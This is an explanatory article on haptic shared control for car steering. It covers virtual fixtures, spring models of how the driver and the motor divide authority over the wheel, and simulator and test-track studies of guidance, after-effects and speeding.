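In haptic shared control, a driver and a motor both apply force to the same steering wheel. Their combined forces determine the wheel's position, and the car follows it, so the system needs no switch to decide who is steering. The position depends on how stiffly each side holds the wheel, and a designer can set the motor's stiffness but not the driver's.

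### Rulers made of software

A ruler guides a pencil along a straight line and can stop a knife that slips. Rosenberg (1992), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance*, proposed similar software aids for operators of remote robot arms. A computer would apply forces to the operator's control as if the hand had met a solid surface. He called these surfaces virtual fixtures and published the idea again in 1993.

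A virtual fixture isn't a solid object at the remote site, so it can pass through other objects there. Rosenberg imagined a surgeon operating through a robot, with a virtual plane inside the patient's body. The plane would stop the scalpel at a set depth, and a groove in the plane would guide the cut. The computer creates the surface on the operator's side of the link, so a communication delay doesn't affect how it feels. But if the patient moves, the surface stays where it was unless its position is updated.

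Eight people tested the idea by using a robot arm to put pegs into holes, controlling it with a mechanical frame worn on the upper body. The motors of the time could not imitate a hard surface well, so Rosenberg used real acrylic sheets, placed out of view but where the frame would touch them. A horizontal sheet at the height of the holes cut the average movement time from 1.62 to 1.34 seconds. Adding an angled sheet that funnelled the peg towards its hole cut the time to 1.05 seconds.

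Rosenberg reported improvements of up to 70 per cent in information processed per second, but with a fixture that also produced sounds. The time per movement fell by 41 per cent. In another test, people rested their unused left hand on a sheet in front of the holes, and their average time fell from 1.27 to 1.08 seconds. Part of the benefit therefore came from feeling where things were, without any restraint on the working hand.

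*Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation* distinguishes fixtures that guide a hand along a path from those that keep it out of a forbidden region, as the MAKO surgical arm does. Guidance can also be passive or active. In *A Task-Specific Analysis of the Benefit of Haptic Shared Control During Telemanipulation*, Boessenkool, Abbink and colleagues used passive guidance to help people bring a remotely controlled spanner to a bolt. The computer predicted where the spanner would be a tenth of a second later and pushed it towards the ideal path with 1.2 newtons, roughly the weight of a small apple, for each centimetre of predicted error. The computer only pushed sideways to the path, so the arm stayed still if the operator let go. Active guidance would also have pushed the spanner along the path.

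### A spring that follows the road

A fixture for steering a car has to move because the road bends. In *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (2005), Griffiths and Gillespie connected a motor to the steering wheel of a simulator and programmed it to pull the wheel, like a spring, towards an angle that changed with the road. The computer calculated the angle that would steer the car to a point on the centre line 10 metres ahead of the point nearest the car.

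The motor's pull grew by 1.2 newton metres for each radian (about 57 degrees) between the wheel and its target, so a driver holding the wheel 10 degrees off target had to resist 0.21 newton metres. The pull never exceeded 0.82 newton metres, a limit it reached at about 39 degrees, so drivers could always overpower it. They sometimes had to, because Griffiths and Gillespie had placed obstacles on the centre line that the computer couldn't detect.

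With a stiffer spring, the car follows the road better and stays steadier in a gust of wind, but the driver finds it harder to overpower the spring and steer elsewhere. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, called this stiffness the level of haptic authority. They found that none of the studies using a fixed level explained how the designers had chosen it, and that most seemed to have used trial and error.

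The level of haptic authority covers much less than Sheridan's levels of automation, since it concerns only the help a person gets through one control, but it varies continuously rather than in steps. At zero the driver steers by hand, and if the spring acting on the steering wheel is too stiff for her to overcome, the car steers itself.

### From the road to an angle, and from the angle to a force

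Abbink and colleagues separate two calculations. The computer first uses the road and the car's position to work out a target steering angle, then works out how much force to apply to the wheel to bring it towards that angle. The second calculation makes this shared control, because the car would be steering automatically if it used the target angle directly.

Separating the target angle from the force helps an engineer find out why drivers dislike a system. If the wheel pulls towards the middle of the lane on a bend where they like to cut the corner, the target angle is wrong for them, and a softer spring would make the wheel less tiring to resist without correcting the angle. If they agree with the direction but feel that the wheel is dragging their hands along, the force is the problem. Abbink and colleagues' own lane-keeping system looked 0.7 seconds ahead and cut corners roughly as people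 do, yet some drivers still resisted it at times. The group took this as a sign that the system's path did not quite match the drivers' own.

### Where the wheel settles

A simplified model shows how the forces divide authority. It treats the driver's arms as a spring too, and leaves out the tendency of a real steering wheel to return to the centre by itself. Let *θ*<sub>h</sub> be the angle the driver wants, *k*<sub>h</sub> the stiffness of her arms, *θ*<sub>m</sub> the machine's target angle and *K* its level of haptic authority. The wheel comes to rest at the angle *θ* where the two torques cancel:

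$$k_h(\theta_h - \theta) + K(\theta_m - \theta) = 0$$

Solving for the angle gives

$$\theta = \frac{k_h\theta_h + K\theta_m}{k_h + K}$$

Suppose the driver wants 10 degrees and the machine's target is 4.

| What happens | *k*<sub>h</sub> | *K* | The wheel settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| She holds the wheel firmly | 4 | 2 | 8° |
| She relaxes | 1 | 2 | 6° |
| She lets go | 0 | 2 | 4° |
| She holds firmly, but the machine stiffens | 4 | 8 | 6° |

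The wheel's angle is an average of the angles the driver and the machine are aiming for, weighted by stiffness. In the first row, the driver has four-sixths of the total stiffness, so the wheel moves two-thirds of the way from the machine's angle to hers. She can change her share at any moment by tensing or relaxing her arms. To get 10 degrees with the same stiffness, she has to push as though aiming for 13.

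The model gives only the wheel's resting position. A real wheel takes time to get there, and both target angles change as the car moves. Self-centring also affects where the wheel settles. In the simulator Abbink and Mulder describe in *Neuromuscular Analysis as a Guideline in designing Shared Control*, the wheel returned to the centre with a stiffness of 4.2 newton metres per radian. If a machine with *K* = 2 provided only the spring, that wheel would settle at about 1.3 degrees instead of 4 when the driver let go. To bring the wheel to its target angle, the machine must therefore also supply enough steady torque to cancel the centring.

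### How much the driver's arms can change

Abbink and Mulder measured how much people can vary the stiffness of their arms. Ten students held a steering wheel while a motor turned it unpredictably. They had to resist the motor, relax, or give way by keeping the force on their hands as close to zero as possible. For slow movements, a given torque turned the wheel about a thousand times further when people gave way than when they resisted. Their arms yielded more when they gave way than when they relaxed, so giving way was an active response. Muscles and reflexes can respond to a force faster than people can respond to what they see.

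In the example with *K* = 2, raising the stiffness of the driver's arms from 0.1 to 100 moves the wheel from 4.3 to 9.9 degrees. At the same setting, the machine can therefore do nearly all of the steering or hardly any of it. The level of haptic authority that a designer sets only partly determines how the steering is divided, because the division also depends on the stiffness of the driver's arms.

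This makes the forces difficult to tune. If the designer chooses forces that bring a relaxed driver's hands to the target angle, the driver can follow the machine just by holding the wheel. Weaker forces reach the target only when the driver gives way, so she has to cooperate actively, which Abbink and Mulder expected to keep her more involved. Forces that suit a slightly tense driver will be too strong when she relaxes, even if she and the machine agree about where to go.

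In a follow-up, three men made lane changes with weak, medium and strong guidance. Stronger guidance was harder to overrule, and it reduced the difference between relaxing and giving way. The model gives the same result. With *K* = 2, lowering arm stiffness from 1 to 0.1 moves the wheel by 1.7 degrees, but with *K* = 20 it moves it by only about a quarter of a degree. When the machine is much stiffer than the driver's arms, relaxing them has little effect on the wheel. Abbink and Mulder therefore wanted designers to limit the wheel's stiffness according to how strongly people can resist.

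### Mixing inputs instead of forces

A car can also combine the two angles electronically, which engineers call input mixing. This requires steer-by-wire, in which no mechanical connection links the steering wheel to the road wheels. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, write the combination as

$$u = \lambda u_a + (1 - \lambda)u_d$$

where *u*<sub>d</sub> is the driver's command, *u*<sub>a</sub> is the automation's, and *λ* is the automation's weight, between 0 and 1. Suppose the driver has 30 per cent of the weight. If she turns the wheel to 10 degrees and the automation's command is 4, the car steers as if the wheel were at

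$$0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 10 = 5.8 \text{ degrees}$$

It makes no difference how firmly she holds the wheel. To get 10 degrees, she has to turn it to 24.

The spring model also produces a weighted average, with *λ* equal to *K* / (*k*<sub>h</sub> + *K*). In that model, the driver helps set the weight with her muscles and can feel the machine's contribution. With input mixing, the software sets the weight, and without any added force on the wheel she may not know that the automation is acting. The car's response to a given wheel angle also changes whenever the weight does. If her share rises from 30 to 50 per cent while she is holding the wheel at 24 degrees, the command to the car jumps from 10 to 14 degrees.

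A driver can overrule input mixing with fixed weights, as she does here by turning to 24 degrees, although Abbink and Mulder write that she cannot. Their claim is true of a system that responds to her extra effort by correcting the car still more. Marcano and colleagues also give the automation the final say when there is no mechanical link, and give it to the driver when there is a link and she pushes hard enough. The link lets her prevail only if the motor is weaker than she is. Input mixing may be better when the driver's own action is the danger, such as when she panics and wrenches the wheel, because strength gives her no advantage.

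A design for aircraft combines features of both approaches. Abbink and colleagues describe a "haptic flight director" in which the automation flies the aircraft while the pilot keeps the stick centred. The pilot feels the automation's commands as forces on the stick, and adds a command by moving it away from the centre. They object that the pilot has to resist the forces to let the automation carry out its commands, whereas in ordinary haptic guidance the pilot does so by following them. The position of the stick also does not show the pilot the full command to the aircraft.

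### Letting the stiffness follow the danger

The machine doesn't have to keep the same stiffness for a whole journey. Abbink and colleagues let *K* increase when a situation becomes critical and the driver isn't responding adequately, so that guidance stays light on an easy stretch of road. Their early lane-keeping system judged danger by the car's distance from its intended path. A formula that Gibo showed in the introduction to a 2016 tutorial on shared control has this form, written here with signs chosen so that both terms guide the car back:

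$$T = K_f E + K_s|E|(x_{opt} - x)$$

*T* is the torque from the motor, *E* is the car's sideways error, *x* is the angle of the wheel and *x*<sub>opt</sub> is the target angle. *K*<sub>f</sub> and *K*<sub>s</sub> are settings. The first term is a push that grows with the error. The second acts like a spring whose stiffness also grows with the error, so it is twice as stiff at 40 centimetres from the path as at 20. When the car is exactly on the path, both terms are zero.

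A car's position in the lane is a crude measure of danger, because many drivers don't try to stay in the centre. In *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019) instead based the wheel's stiffness on the time until the car would cross a lane marking. If a driver is 40 centimetres from the marking and travelling parallel to it, she won't cross it, so the wheel stays soft. If she starts drifting towards it at 20 centimetres a second, she will cross it in two seconds, so the wheel stiffens.

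One version stiffened the steering wheel in both directions, and another only toward the nearby marking, so the driver could still steer away freely. In an exploratory simulator study, 14 drivers kept about as much distance from danger with either version as with a permanently stiff wheel, and they fought smaller forces.

The drawback is that the machine becomes hardest to overrule when it calculates that the driver is making a dangerous mistake, and that calculation is sometimes wrong. If a driver swerved out of her lane to avoid a lorry that the sensors had missed, the wheel would stiffen because she was about to cross a marking, just as she needed to turn it. In the earlier example, raising *K* from 2 to 8 reduces the angle she gets from 8 degrees to 6.

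### Letting the driver's grip decide

The driver can set the stiffness herself, for example through her grip. This makes the automation adaptable rather than adaptive, because she makes the change. But a firm grip could mean either that she disagrees and wants the machine to yield, or that the task has become difficult and she wants more help.

In *Adaptable Haptic Shared Control based on Grip Force*, Hilte (2017) chose to soften the guidance when a person grips harder. H-Mode follows the same logic when a firm grip brings the driver into tight rein. An earlier study of people pinching a control with their fingers had tried both this rule and its opposite, and both reduced the forces people had to fight. Hilte argues that the guidance is right most of the time, so under the opposite rule people would have to squeeze constantly to get help they want.

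Gripping harder tends to stiffen the driver's arm as well as lower *K*, and both changes give her more authority over the wheel. If her stiffness rises from 4 to 8 in the example and *K* stays at 2, the wheel goes from 8 to 8.8 degrees. If *K* also falls to 1, the wheel goes to 9.3 degrees.

Hilte tested the rule with 18 people, who used a joystick to steer a dot along a winding path and around obstacles that the guidance ignored. They followed the path as accurately as with ordinary guidance and met less resistance at the obstacles, though they briefly had to grip harder. Hilte had expected them to grip harder for larger obstacles, but they did not, and they rated the system no more useful or satisfying than ordinary guidance. The dot moved at a constant speed and collisions had no serious consequences, so the experiment can't show whether a frightened driver would squeeze the wheel for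 the right reason.

### Why an accelerator pedal is different

Before turning to steering, Abbink's group worked on an accelerator pedal that became stiffer as the car ahead got closer. A driver could keep a steady distance by pressing with constant force and letting the pedal move her foot.

In a simplified example, a force of 20 newtons presses a pedal down 20 millimetres. If the pedal becomes twice as stiff, the same force presses it down only 10 millimetres, and the car slows without the driver deciding anything. She can still press harder if she wants to overtake.

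A designer can move gradually from manual to automatic steering by making the steering wheel stiffer. A very stiff wheel stays at the machine's target angle, which can be left, right or straight ahead, so the machine is steering. Stiffening this accelerator pedal doesn't automate speed control in the same way. A very stiff pedal can only stay up, which prevents the driver from accelerating, but the machine isn't accelerating either, so neither sets the speed.

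### Softening the wheel to help a driver swerve

A system that guides the car along a single path will resist when the driver needs to leave it, as in an everyday lane change. The designer could switch the guidance off whenever the indicator is on, but drivers sometimes forget to indicate. Abbink and colleagues describe a system that instead monitors the surroundings and the driver's force on the wheel, and switches its target to the next lane when both fit a lane change. To the driver, this feels like pushing the car over a small hill, which is lower if she has indicated.

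When a pedestrian steps into the road, a car may detect the danger but be unable to tell whether it is better to go left or right. In a 2010 design by Della Penna and colleagues, reported in Abbink's paper, the machine lowers the steering stiffness around the angle that leads straight into the obstacle, so the driver can turn easily to either side. Once she starts turning, the machine guides her along a new path on that side.

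In the most urgent cases the stiffness can become negative, which means that the motor pushes the wheel away from that angle instead of back to it. Suppose straight ahead is 0 degrees, the driver's arms have a stiffness of 4 and she aims for 3 degrees to the left. With *K* = 2, the spring model puts the wheel at 2 degrees. With *K* = −2, it gives

$$\theta = \frac{4 \times 3 + (-2) \times 0}{4 - 2} = 6 \text{ degrees}$$

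The motor now doubles her movement. If she wants to continue straight ahead, she has to tense her arms to hold the wheel there.

In a simulator, drivers avoided more crashes with this design than without any guidance, and they used less force. But in the model, if the driver relaxes until her stiffness is 1, the total stiffness becomes negative and the wheel has no stable position near the centre. A small nudge, perhaps from a bump in the road, would then send it to one side. A real wheel's self-centring reduces this risk, but the design leaves the choice to the driver only if she holds the wheel firmly enough.

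Another limit of forces in such manoeuvres is that they show the driver which way to steer now but not what the machine will do a few seconds later. In *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, Vreugdenhil (2019) added a visual display to the forces.

### Four separate design choices

Older controllers often tied the target path and the forces together, so changing one also changed the other. Van Paassen, Boink and colleagues (2017), in *Four design choices for haptic shared control*, proposed setting them separately and divided the step from angle to force into three further choices.

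| Choice | What the designer sets | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human-compatible reference | The path and steering angles the machine follows | A path closer to the driver's own gives fewer reasons to disagree |
| Level of haptic support | Torque for the curve itself, even when the car is exactly on the path | More support leaves the driver less turning to do |
| Strength of haptic feedback | Torque in response to an error | Stronger feedback corrects errors more forcefully |
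| Level of haptic authority | Stiffness around the target angle | More authority makes other angles harder to hold |

Support supplies steering torque while the car is still on its path, whereas feedback acts only after the car has left it. On a wheel with a centring stiffness of 4.2 newton metres per radian, holding 10 degrees through a bend takes 0.73 newton metres. With full support, the motor supplies all of it. With half support, the motor supplies 0.37 newton metres and the driver supplies the rest. If the driver then lets go, the wheel falls back to 5 degrees and the car starts to run wide. With feedback alone, the driver would have to begin every bend without help.

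Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, built the first controller on this scheme. They recorded how 16 people steered through bends by hand, fitted a model to their average path and used it as the reference. They compared the new controller with an older one that followed the centre of the road. With the new controller, the driver and the motor pushed in opposite directions less than half as often, and drivers used less than a third of the torque.

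These were the same 16 people whose steering had supplied the reference, so the controller might suit other drivers less well. They also didn't rate it as more useful or satisfying than the old one, even though they fought it much less. Scholtens and colleagues added no stiffness beyond that of the ordinary wheel, so their study doesn't show how much the fourth choice would have mattered. *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* (Huijsing, Pool and colleagues, 2026) has since examined which choices drivers accept.

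### Learning an individual driver's path

An average path still differs from most people's own. *The effect of trial-by-trial adaptation on conflicts in haptic shared control* describes a test in which 12 people repeated a movement with different kinds of guidance. The guidance started from either the centre line or a path based on how that person had moved without help, and the experiment tested the effect of adapting it from one trial to the next. Abbink and Mulder suggested similar adaptation for cars. If a driver keeps resisting in certain bends, the machine could learn that she cuts corners differently and change its path.

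This would remove the disagreement, whereas a softer spring only makes it easier for the driver to overrule the machine. Suppose that after each bend the machine moves its target 30 per cent of the way towards the angle where the wheel settled. The driver again wants 10 degrees and the machine starts at 4. If she holds the wheel firmly, with *k*<sub>h</sub> = 4 and *K* = 2, the machine's target reaches about 8 degrees after five bends. If she is relaxed, with *k*<sub>h</sub> = 1, it reaches only about 6.5.

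The machine learns least from a driver who tends to yield, because the wheel's position doesn't show whether she agrees or just isn't resisting. Faster learning would help her, but the machine would also be quicker to copy a tired driver's drift towards the edge of the lane.

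## What steering guidance does for drivers, and what happens when it stops

Researchers have mostly tested steering guidance in simulators, for a few minutes at a time, comparing it with unassisted steering. It works well in these tests. Griffiths and Gillespie used a motor that pulled the wheel like a spring towards an angle that followed the road. When 11 people drove a winding two-kilometre course at 24 kilometres per hour, their typical error in following the centre line was 30 per cent lower with the guidance on.

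In a second experiment, the screen stayed blank until the driver pressed a key, which showed the road for one second. Drivers pressed the key 29 per cent less often with the spring, and still followed the line better. A driver who needs to look at the road less can check the mirrors more often, but can also look at a phone. In a third experiment, drivers also had to say which of three loudspeakers had just sounded. They answered 18 milliseconds sooner with the spring, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers only about half a metre in that time.

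Steering guidance speeds up drivers' responses more in emergency swerves. Abbink and colleagues report that drivers responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner with Della Penna's wheel, which softens around the angle that leads into an obstacle, than with no guidance. At 30 metres per second, a car travels three metres in that time. They infer that the drivers' muscles and reflexes were responding directly to the wheel, and they report the same effect for an accelerator pedal that pushes back. The comparison was with unsupported driving, so it can't show how much of that time a simple beep would have saved.

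De Winter and Dodou, in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* (2011), list other benefits of the pedal. In simulator studies, drivers using it kept a steadier distance from the car ahead, moved the pedal less and had more attention left for a second task. They also note that some benefits of steering guidance are unsurprising, since a strong enough motor can steer the car by itself.

### When the guidance leads into an obstacle

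The computer couldn't detect the 30 obstacles that Griffiths and Gillespie put on the centre line. Drivers hit more of them with the spring on than with it off.

| Experiment | Reduction in error with the spring | Obstacles hit without the spring | Obstacles hit with the spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal view of the road | 30% | 0.57% | 2.8% |
| One-second glimpses | 41% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Naming the loudspeaker | 38% | 3.4% | 4.3% |

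With a normal view, this amounts to roughly two collisions without the spring and nine with it, out of about 330 obstacles. The increase in the last row could easily be due to chance.

The test was severe because the spring always pulled towards the obstacles. A car steering itself would have hit every one, but drivers overcame the guidance more than nine times in ten, even with only glimpses of the road. However, the error measurements left out the three seconds around each obstacle, or about 90 seconds of a five-minute drive, so the 30 per cent improvement applies only to the stretches where the guidance was right.

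Griffiths and Gillespie suggested that the car could switch the guidance off and sound a warning when it detects an obstacle. This would help with obstacles the sensors can detect, but not with the stationary lorry that our driver's car missed.

### De Winter and Dodou's case against constant guidance

De Winter and Dodou saw collisions like these as part of a wider problem. They accepted that guidance helps in the routine driving it was designed for, but argued that road safety depends more on dangerous situations, in which the guidance may be wrong or missing. A sensor can mismeasure the radius of a bend, a component can fail, or the driver may need to make an emergency manoeuvre the system doesn't support. The driver, who has got used to steering by sight and touch, then has to steer by sight alone.

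Experiments on arm movements suggest that a driver will make mistakes at first when steering guidance stops. In one, a robot pushed people's hands sideways as they reached for a target. With practice they learned to reach straight. When the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing, their hands curved the other way, in roughly a mirror image of their first attempts. Researchers call this an after-effect. The nervous system has learned to expect the force and keeps correcting for it after it is gone.

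De Winter and Dodou also expected longer-lasting harm, based on the guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni and colleagues set out in 1984. According to this hypothesis, extra feedback improves performance while people receive it but leaves them worse at the task afterwards, because they come to depend on the feedback and don't learn to use the information that the task itself provides.

In a 1994 experiment by Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, people learned to move a lever to a target position without seeing it. One group had a solid block that stopped the lever at the target in 83 per cent of the practice trials. The other group had the block in half of the early trials, falling in steps to 16 per cent. Everyone was perfectly accurate with the block in place. Without it, both groups did worse, but the group that had used it more made larger errors, especially the next day and with a new target.

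De Winter and Dodou concluded that a car should help a driver only when her steering goes beyond set limits, an approach called bandwidth feedback. De Winter had helped to test it on people without a driving licence, using a seat that vibrated when they were more than half a metre from the centre of the lane. They stayed within that distance more of the time than people whose seat vibrated when they were within it, both during practice and after the vibration was removed. Bandwidth feedback also becomes less frequent by itself as a learner improves.

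The argument is convincing about after-effects but less convincing about lasting harm. The people with the lever were learning a new movement, whereas most drivers who buy a car with steering guidance learned to steer long ago. The block, unlike a guided steering wheel, was also impossible to push through, and the vibrating seat didn't steer at all.

Evidence also suggests that people retain skills like steering well. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which people practised keeping a model aeroplane level and pointed straight ahead. After a break of one or two years they were worse than when they had stopped, but they recovered in about 15 minutes. That is reassuring if a driver switches the guidance off before setting out, but a driver whose guidance fails in the middle of a bend has no time to recover the skill.

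### Switching the guidance off before a bend

In 2015 Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter published a direct test of constant guidance against the bandwidth approach. They had 32 people drive a simulated car along a single lane 3.6 metres wide. The computer held the speed at 100 kilometres per hour, and there was no other traffic. The drivers also had to press a button whenever a red square appeared. Each person drove for a little over seven minutes in each of five conditions:

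- **Manual:** no guidance.
- **Single band:** guidance only while the computer predicted that the car would be more than 50 centimetres from the centre of the lane one second later.
- **Double band:** guidance that started at the same limit but continued until the predicted error was below 10 centimetres.
- **Continuous:** constant guidance towards the centre.
- **Strong continuous:** the same guidance with twice the force.

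Near the end of each drive, the guidance stopped without warning 41 metres before a right-hand bend. The drivers knew it might stop, but not when. The table compares this bend with an identical one earlier in the drive and gives averages across the drivers.

| | Manual | Single band | Double band | Continuous | Strong continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the centre | 23 cm | 21 cm | 19 cm | 16 cm | 14 cm |
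| The same if nobody held the wheel | – | 49 cm | 33 cm | 29 cm | 16 cm |
| Largest distance before the shutdown | 77 cm | 60 cm | 55 cm | 59 cm | 55 cm |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 35 | 33 | 30 | 28 | 24 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to +2) | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Largest distance in the earlier bend | 44 cm | 42 cm | 37 cm | 34 cm | 27 cm |
| Largest distance in the bend after the shutdown | 46 cm | 46 cm | 48 cm | 56 cm | 68 cm |

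While the guidance was working, all four versions prevented large errors about equally well. Continuous guidance also kept the car closer to the centre, and drivers found it more satisfying than the single band, which some called annoying and hard to interpret. Drivers reported lower workload as the guidance increased, but they reacted to the red squares at almost the same speed in every condition.

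The second row shows how much the drivers contributed. With ordinary continuous guidance, the car would have averaged 29 centimetres from the centre by itself. People steering by hand averaged 23, and drivers and guidance together averaged 16. With strong guidance, the car would have averaged 16 centimetres by itself, and having a driver reduced this by only about 2. Some drivers in this condition nearly let go of the wheel, while others fought the guidance.

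The after-effects appeared as de Winter and Dodou had predicted. Drivers who had been using strong guidance strayed 68 centimetres from the centre in the bend, compared with 46 centimetres for those driving manually. Neither bandwidth version produced a detectable after-effect. In a lane of this width, a car 1.8 metres wide has 90 centimetres to spare on each side. The standard deviation with strong guidance was 27 centimetres, so a few drivers may well have left the lane.

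Drivers who had been pushing hard against continuous guidance just before it stopped tended to stray further towards the inside of the bend. This fits the spring model, in which the wheel's angle depends on the balance between the driver's force and the guidance system's. When the guidance stops, nothing opposes the driver's push, so the wheel turns further.

Petermeijer and his co-authors thought the after-effects were less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. After strong guidance stopped, drivers' closest approach to crossing a lane marking averaged 3.7 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds in ordinary manual driving. But the first figure covers 14 seconds of driving and the second about six and a half minutes, which gave drivers far more chances to drift close to a marking. In manual driving through the same bend, the closest approach averaged 5.2 seconds. The after-effects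 were brief, however, and drivers adapted quickly.

The problem with bandwidth guidance was instead that most drivers didn't notice when it stopped, because it had rarely been active. With the single band, drivers were beyond the 50-centimetre limit only 2.8 per cent of the time. Drivers with continuous guidance usually felt it stop, but a driver with bandwidth guidance could go on for miles believing that the car would correct her steering if she drifted.

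The experiment supports de Winter and Dodou on after-effects, but seven minutes in each condition is too short to test whether people lose skill over months or years. The experiment also tested only guidance that disappears. If a faulty sensor made the wheel pull towards the wrong lane, a driver using continuous guidance might have to resist the pull at once, but she would also feel early that something was wrong.

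### Driving faster with help

Drivers can also respond to guidance by taking more risks, which researchers call behavioural adaptation. De Winter and colleagues give the example of ships in the middle of the twentieth century, which travelled faster after they were fitted with radar. Neither Griffiths and Gillespie nor Petermeijer's group could have detected a change in speed, because their simulators kept speed constant.

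In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman (2016) had 24 drivers steer a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a lane 2.2 metres wide, with cones on both sides. The drivers chose their own speed and were asked to drive as they normally would while hitting as few cones as possible.

| Guidance | Mean speed |
|---|---|
| None | 105.7 km/h |
| Continuous | 113.3 km/h |
| Only when the car was likely to leave the lane | 108.3 km/h |
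| Continuous, but fading out between 125 and 130 km/h | 106.4 km/h |

Drivers went more than 7 kilometres per hour faster with continuous guidance than without any, which gives a car about 15 per cent more energy in a crash. They still kept a larger margin before crossing the edge of the lane than when they steered unaided, so on this measure they used only part of the safety gain to go faster. But the guidance does not help a driver brake for a pedestrian, and the extra speed makes that situation more dangerous.

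The other two designs prevented a significant increase in speed. With the one that faded out, 14 of the 24 drivers never went fast enough to lose any guidance, so expecting to lose it seems to have been enough to limit their speed. However, Melman had explained each design beforehand and encouraged everyone to go above 130 kilometres per hour in training, to feel the guidance disappear. Drivers may have taken this as a hint about which speeds were acceptable. An ordinary driver who has never read the manual might not slow down.

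The narrow lane probably made the effect easier to find. With only 20 centimetres to spare on each side, better steering lets people go faster, whereas on an ordinary motorway steering accuracy seldom limits speed. An earlier study by Mars and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between 12 people who drove with guidance and 12 who drove without it, for about three hours in all. People differ so much in how fast they drive that a difference of 7 kilometres per hour could easily go undetected between two groups of 12. Melman's drivers each tried every condition, which makes such a difference much easier to detect.

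### A lorry on a test track

In *Design and real-world evaluation of lane-keeping support for truck drivers*, Roozendaal (2017) had 16 Volvo employees drive a heavy lorry around a 6.3-kilometre oval at 85 kilometres per hour. The lorry was 2.45 metres wide and the lane 3.6 metres, which left less than 60 centimetres on each side, less room for error than a car would have. On some laps the drivers also had to find the largest circle on a tablet beside the wheel.

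Roozendaal compared manual steering with three kinds of guidance. Two were bandwidth designs that started pushing when the predicted error exceeded 40 centimetres. One stopped once the error fell below that limit, and the other continued until the lorry was within 15 centimetres of the centre. The third design guided continuously and pushed harder near the edges.

On the straights, the number of lane departures didn't differ reliably between the conditions, but their duration did. Departures lasted about six seconds on average when drivers steered by hand, whether or not they were using the tablet, and about 1.6 seconds with continuous guidance. The bandwidth design that guided the lorry back towards the centre also shortened departures significantly, but the simpler bandwidth design did not.

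Continuous guidance also reduced the swerving caused by distraction. The position of drivers using the tablet varied by 13.3 centimetres without guidance and by 10.8 with continuous guidance, which is about the same as for undistracted drivers without guidance. This is useful evidence for guidance as a safety measure, since drivers will look at screens even when their employers tell them not to.

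None of the designs helped much in the bends, and drivers didn't like them there. All three measured errors from the middle of the lane, but people don't keep a lorry in one place within it. When steering by hand without distraction, they drove about 25 centimetres left of the centre on the straights and only 7 centimetres left of it in the right-hand bend. Overall, drivers preferred continuous guidance, which agrees with the simulator results.

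The drivers worked for the manufacturer and already knew about driver assistance, so they may have been more tolerant than other lorry drivers. Roozendaal also didn't switch the guidance off unexpectedly, so the track results can't confirm or rule out the after-effects, though they do confirm some of the benefits that researchers had found in simulators.

### Sharing compared with automation

Most of these experiments test whether guidance is better than no guidance. A manufacturer that can already build a car to steer itself on a motorway must instead choose between letting the car steer while the driver watches and having the two steer together. In their 2011 paper, Abbink and colleagues acknowledged that researchers often assumed the automation behind the forces was perfect. They expected drivers to catch its errors more easily by feeling its actions through the wheel, but said nobody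 had proved this.

Research on automated cars has concentrated on drivers who hand over control completely. De Winter and colleagues cite one review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take back control, and another of 189 studies of the warnings that prompt them to do so. They cite two papers with experiments that compared sharing control with trading it.

*Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, by Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports an experiment that Van Dintel (2019) describes at greater length in *Highly Automated Driving*. Thirty people sat in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 100 kilometres per hour while they did something else. Occasionally the car prompted them to take over, five or seven seconds before it reached a situation it couldn't handle. In one condition, the driver got full control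 immediately. In the other, the car continued to guide the steering after the driver took hold of the wheel.

Drivers who still had guidance kept a steadier course but passed closer to obstacles. They and the motor also pushed against each other more when they had only five seconds before reaching the obstacle. Part of the reason may be that, once the guidance detected that the driver wanted to change lanes, it followed a path that always took four seconds. If a driver took two seconds to look up and start steering, that path would end one second after the car reached the obstacle, so the driver would have to push against the guidance to turn faster. A path that adapted to the time available might remove much of the problem. Still, guidance that steadies an ordinary return to manual driving can hinder a sharp swerve.

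This experiment compares two ways of *ending* automated driving, since the car steered itself beforehand in both conditions. The early H-Mode test came closer to comparing shared control with full automation throughout the drive, and only the drivers in full automation left the road when the automation failed. Drivers on real roads around Minneapolis and Saint Paul preferred a pedal that pushed back over adaptive cruise control, but their preference isn't evidence of safety.

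Because there was so little direct evidence, the 2022 debate between de Winter and Abbink relied heavily on what is known about automation in general. De Winter listed six pitfalls: losing track of the situation or the system's mode, losing skill, having too little or too much to do, behavioural adaptation, relying on automation too much, and failing to use it when it would help. Abbink agreed that these were real but blamed them on trading control rather than on automation itself, and proposed shared control as the solution. He argued that trading works in aviation because airlines select and train their pilots and put two in the cockpit, and because pilots usually have more time to respond than drivers do.

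The simulator results make it hard to attribute all six to trading. Melman's drivers sped up while sharing control, and some people who used strong guidance almost stopped steering. Abbink worked on both experiments. In 2011, De Winter and Dodou had gone further, suggesting that people might over-rely on shared control more readily than on full automation. A driver who has handed over the steering knows that her job is to watch, whereas guidance encourages her to relax and let the wheel move her hands. This hypothesis is plausible for a stiff wheel, but the H-Mode result suggests the opposite.

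Abbink's best reply is that shared control is mainly meant to keep drivers involved, so that they notice when the automation is wrong, rather than to make them steer more accurately. If so, the 30 per cent improvement in following a line is irrelevant, as is de Winter's objection that full automation follows the line even better. The important question is whether a driver who feels the car make a mistake corrects it sooner than one who is only watching. To find out, an experimenter would have to give both drivers the same automation and have it make the same unannounced mistake.

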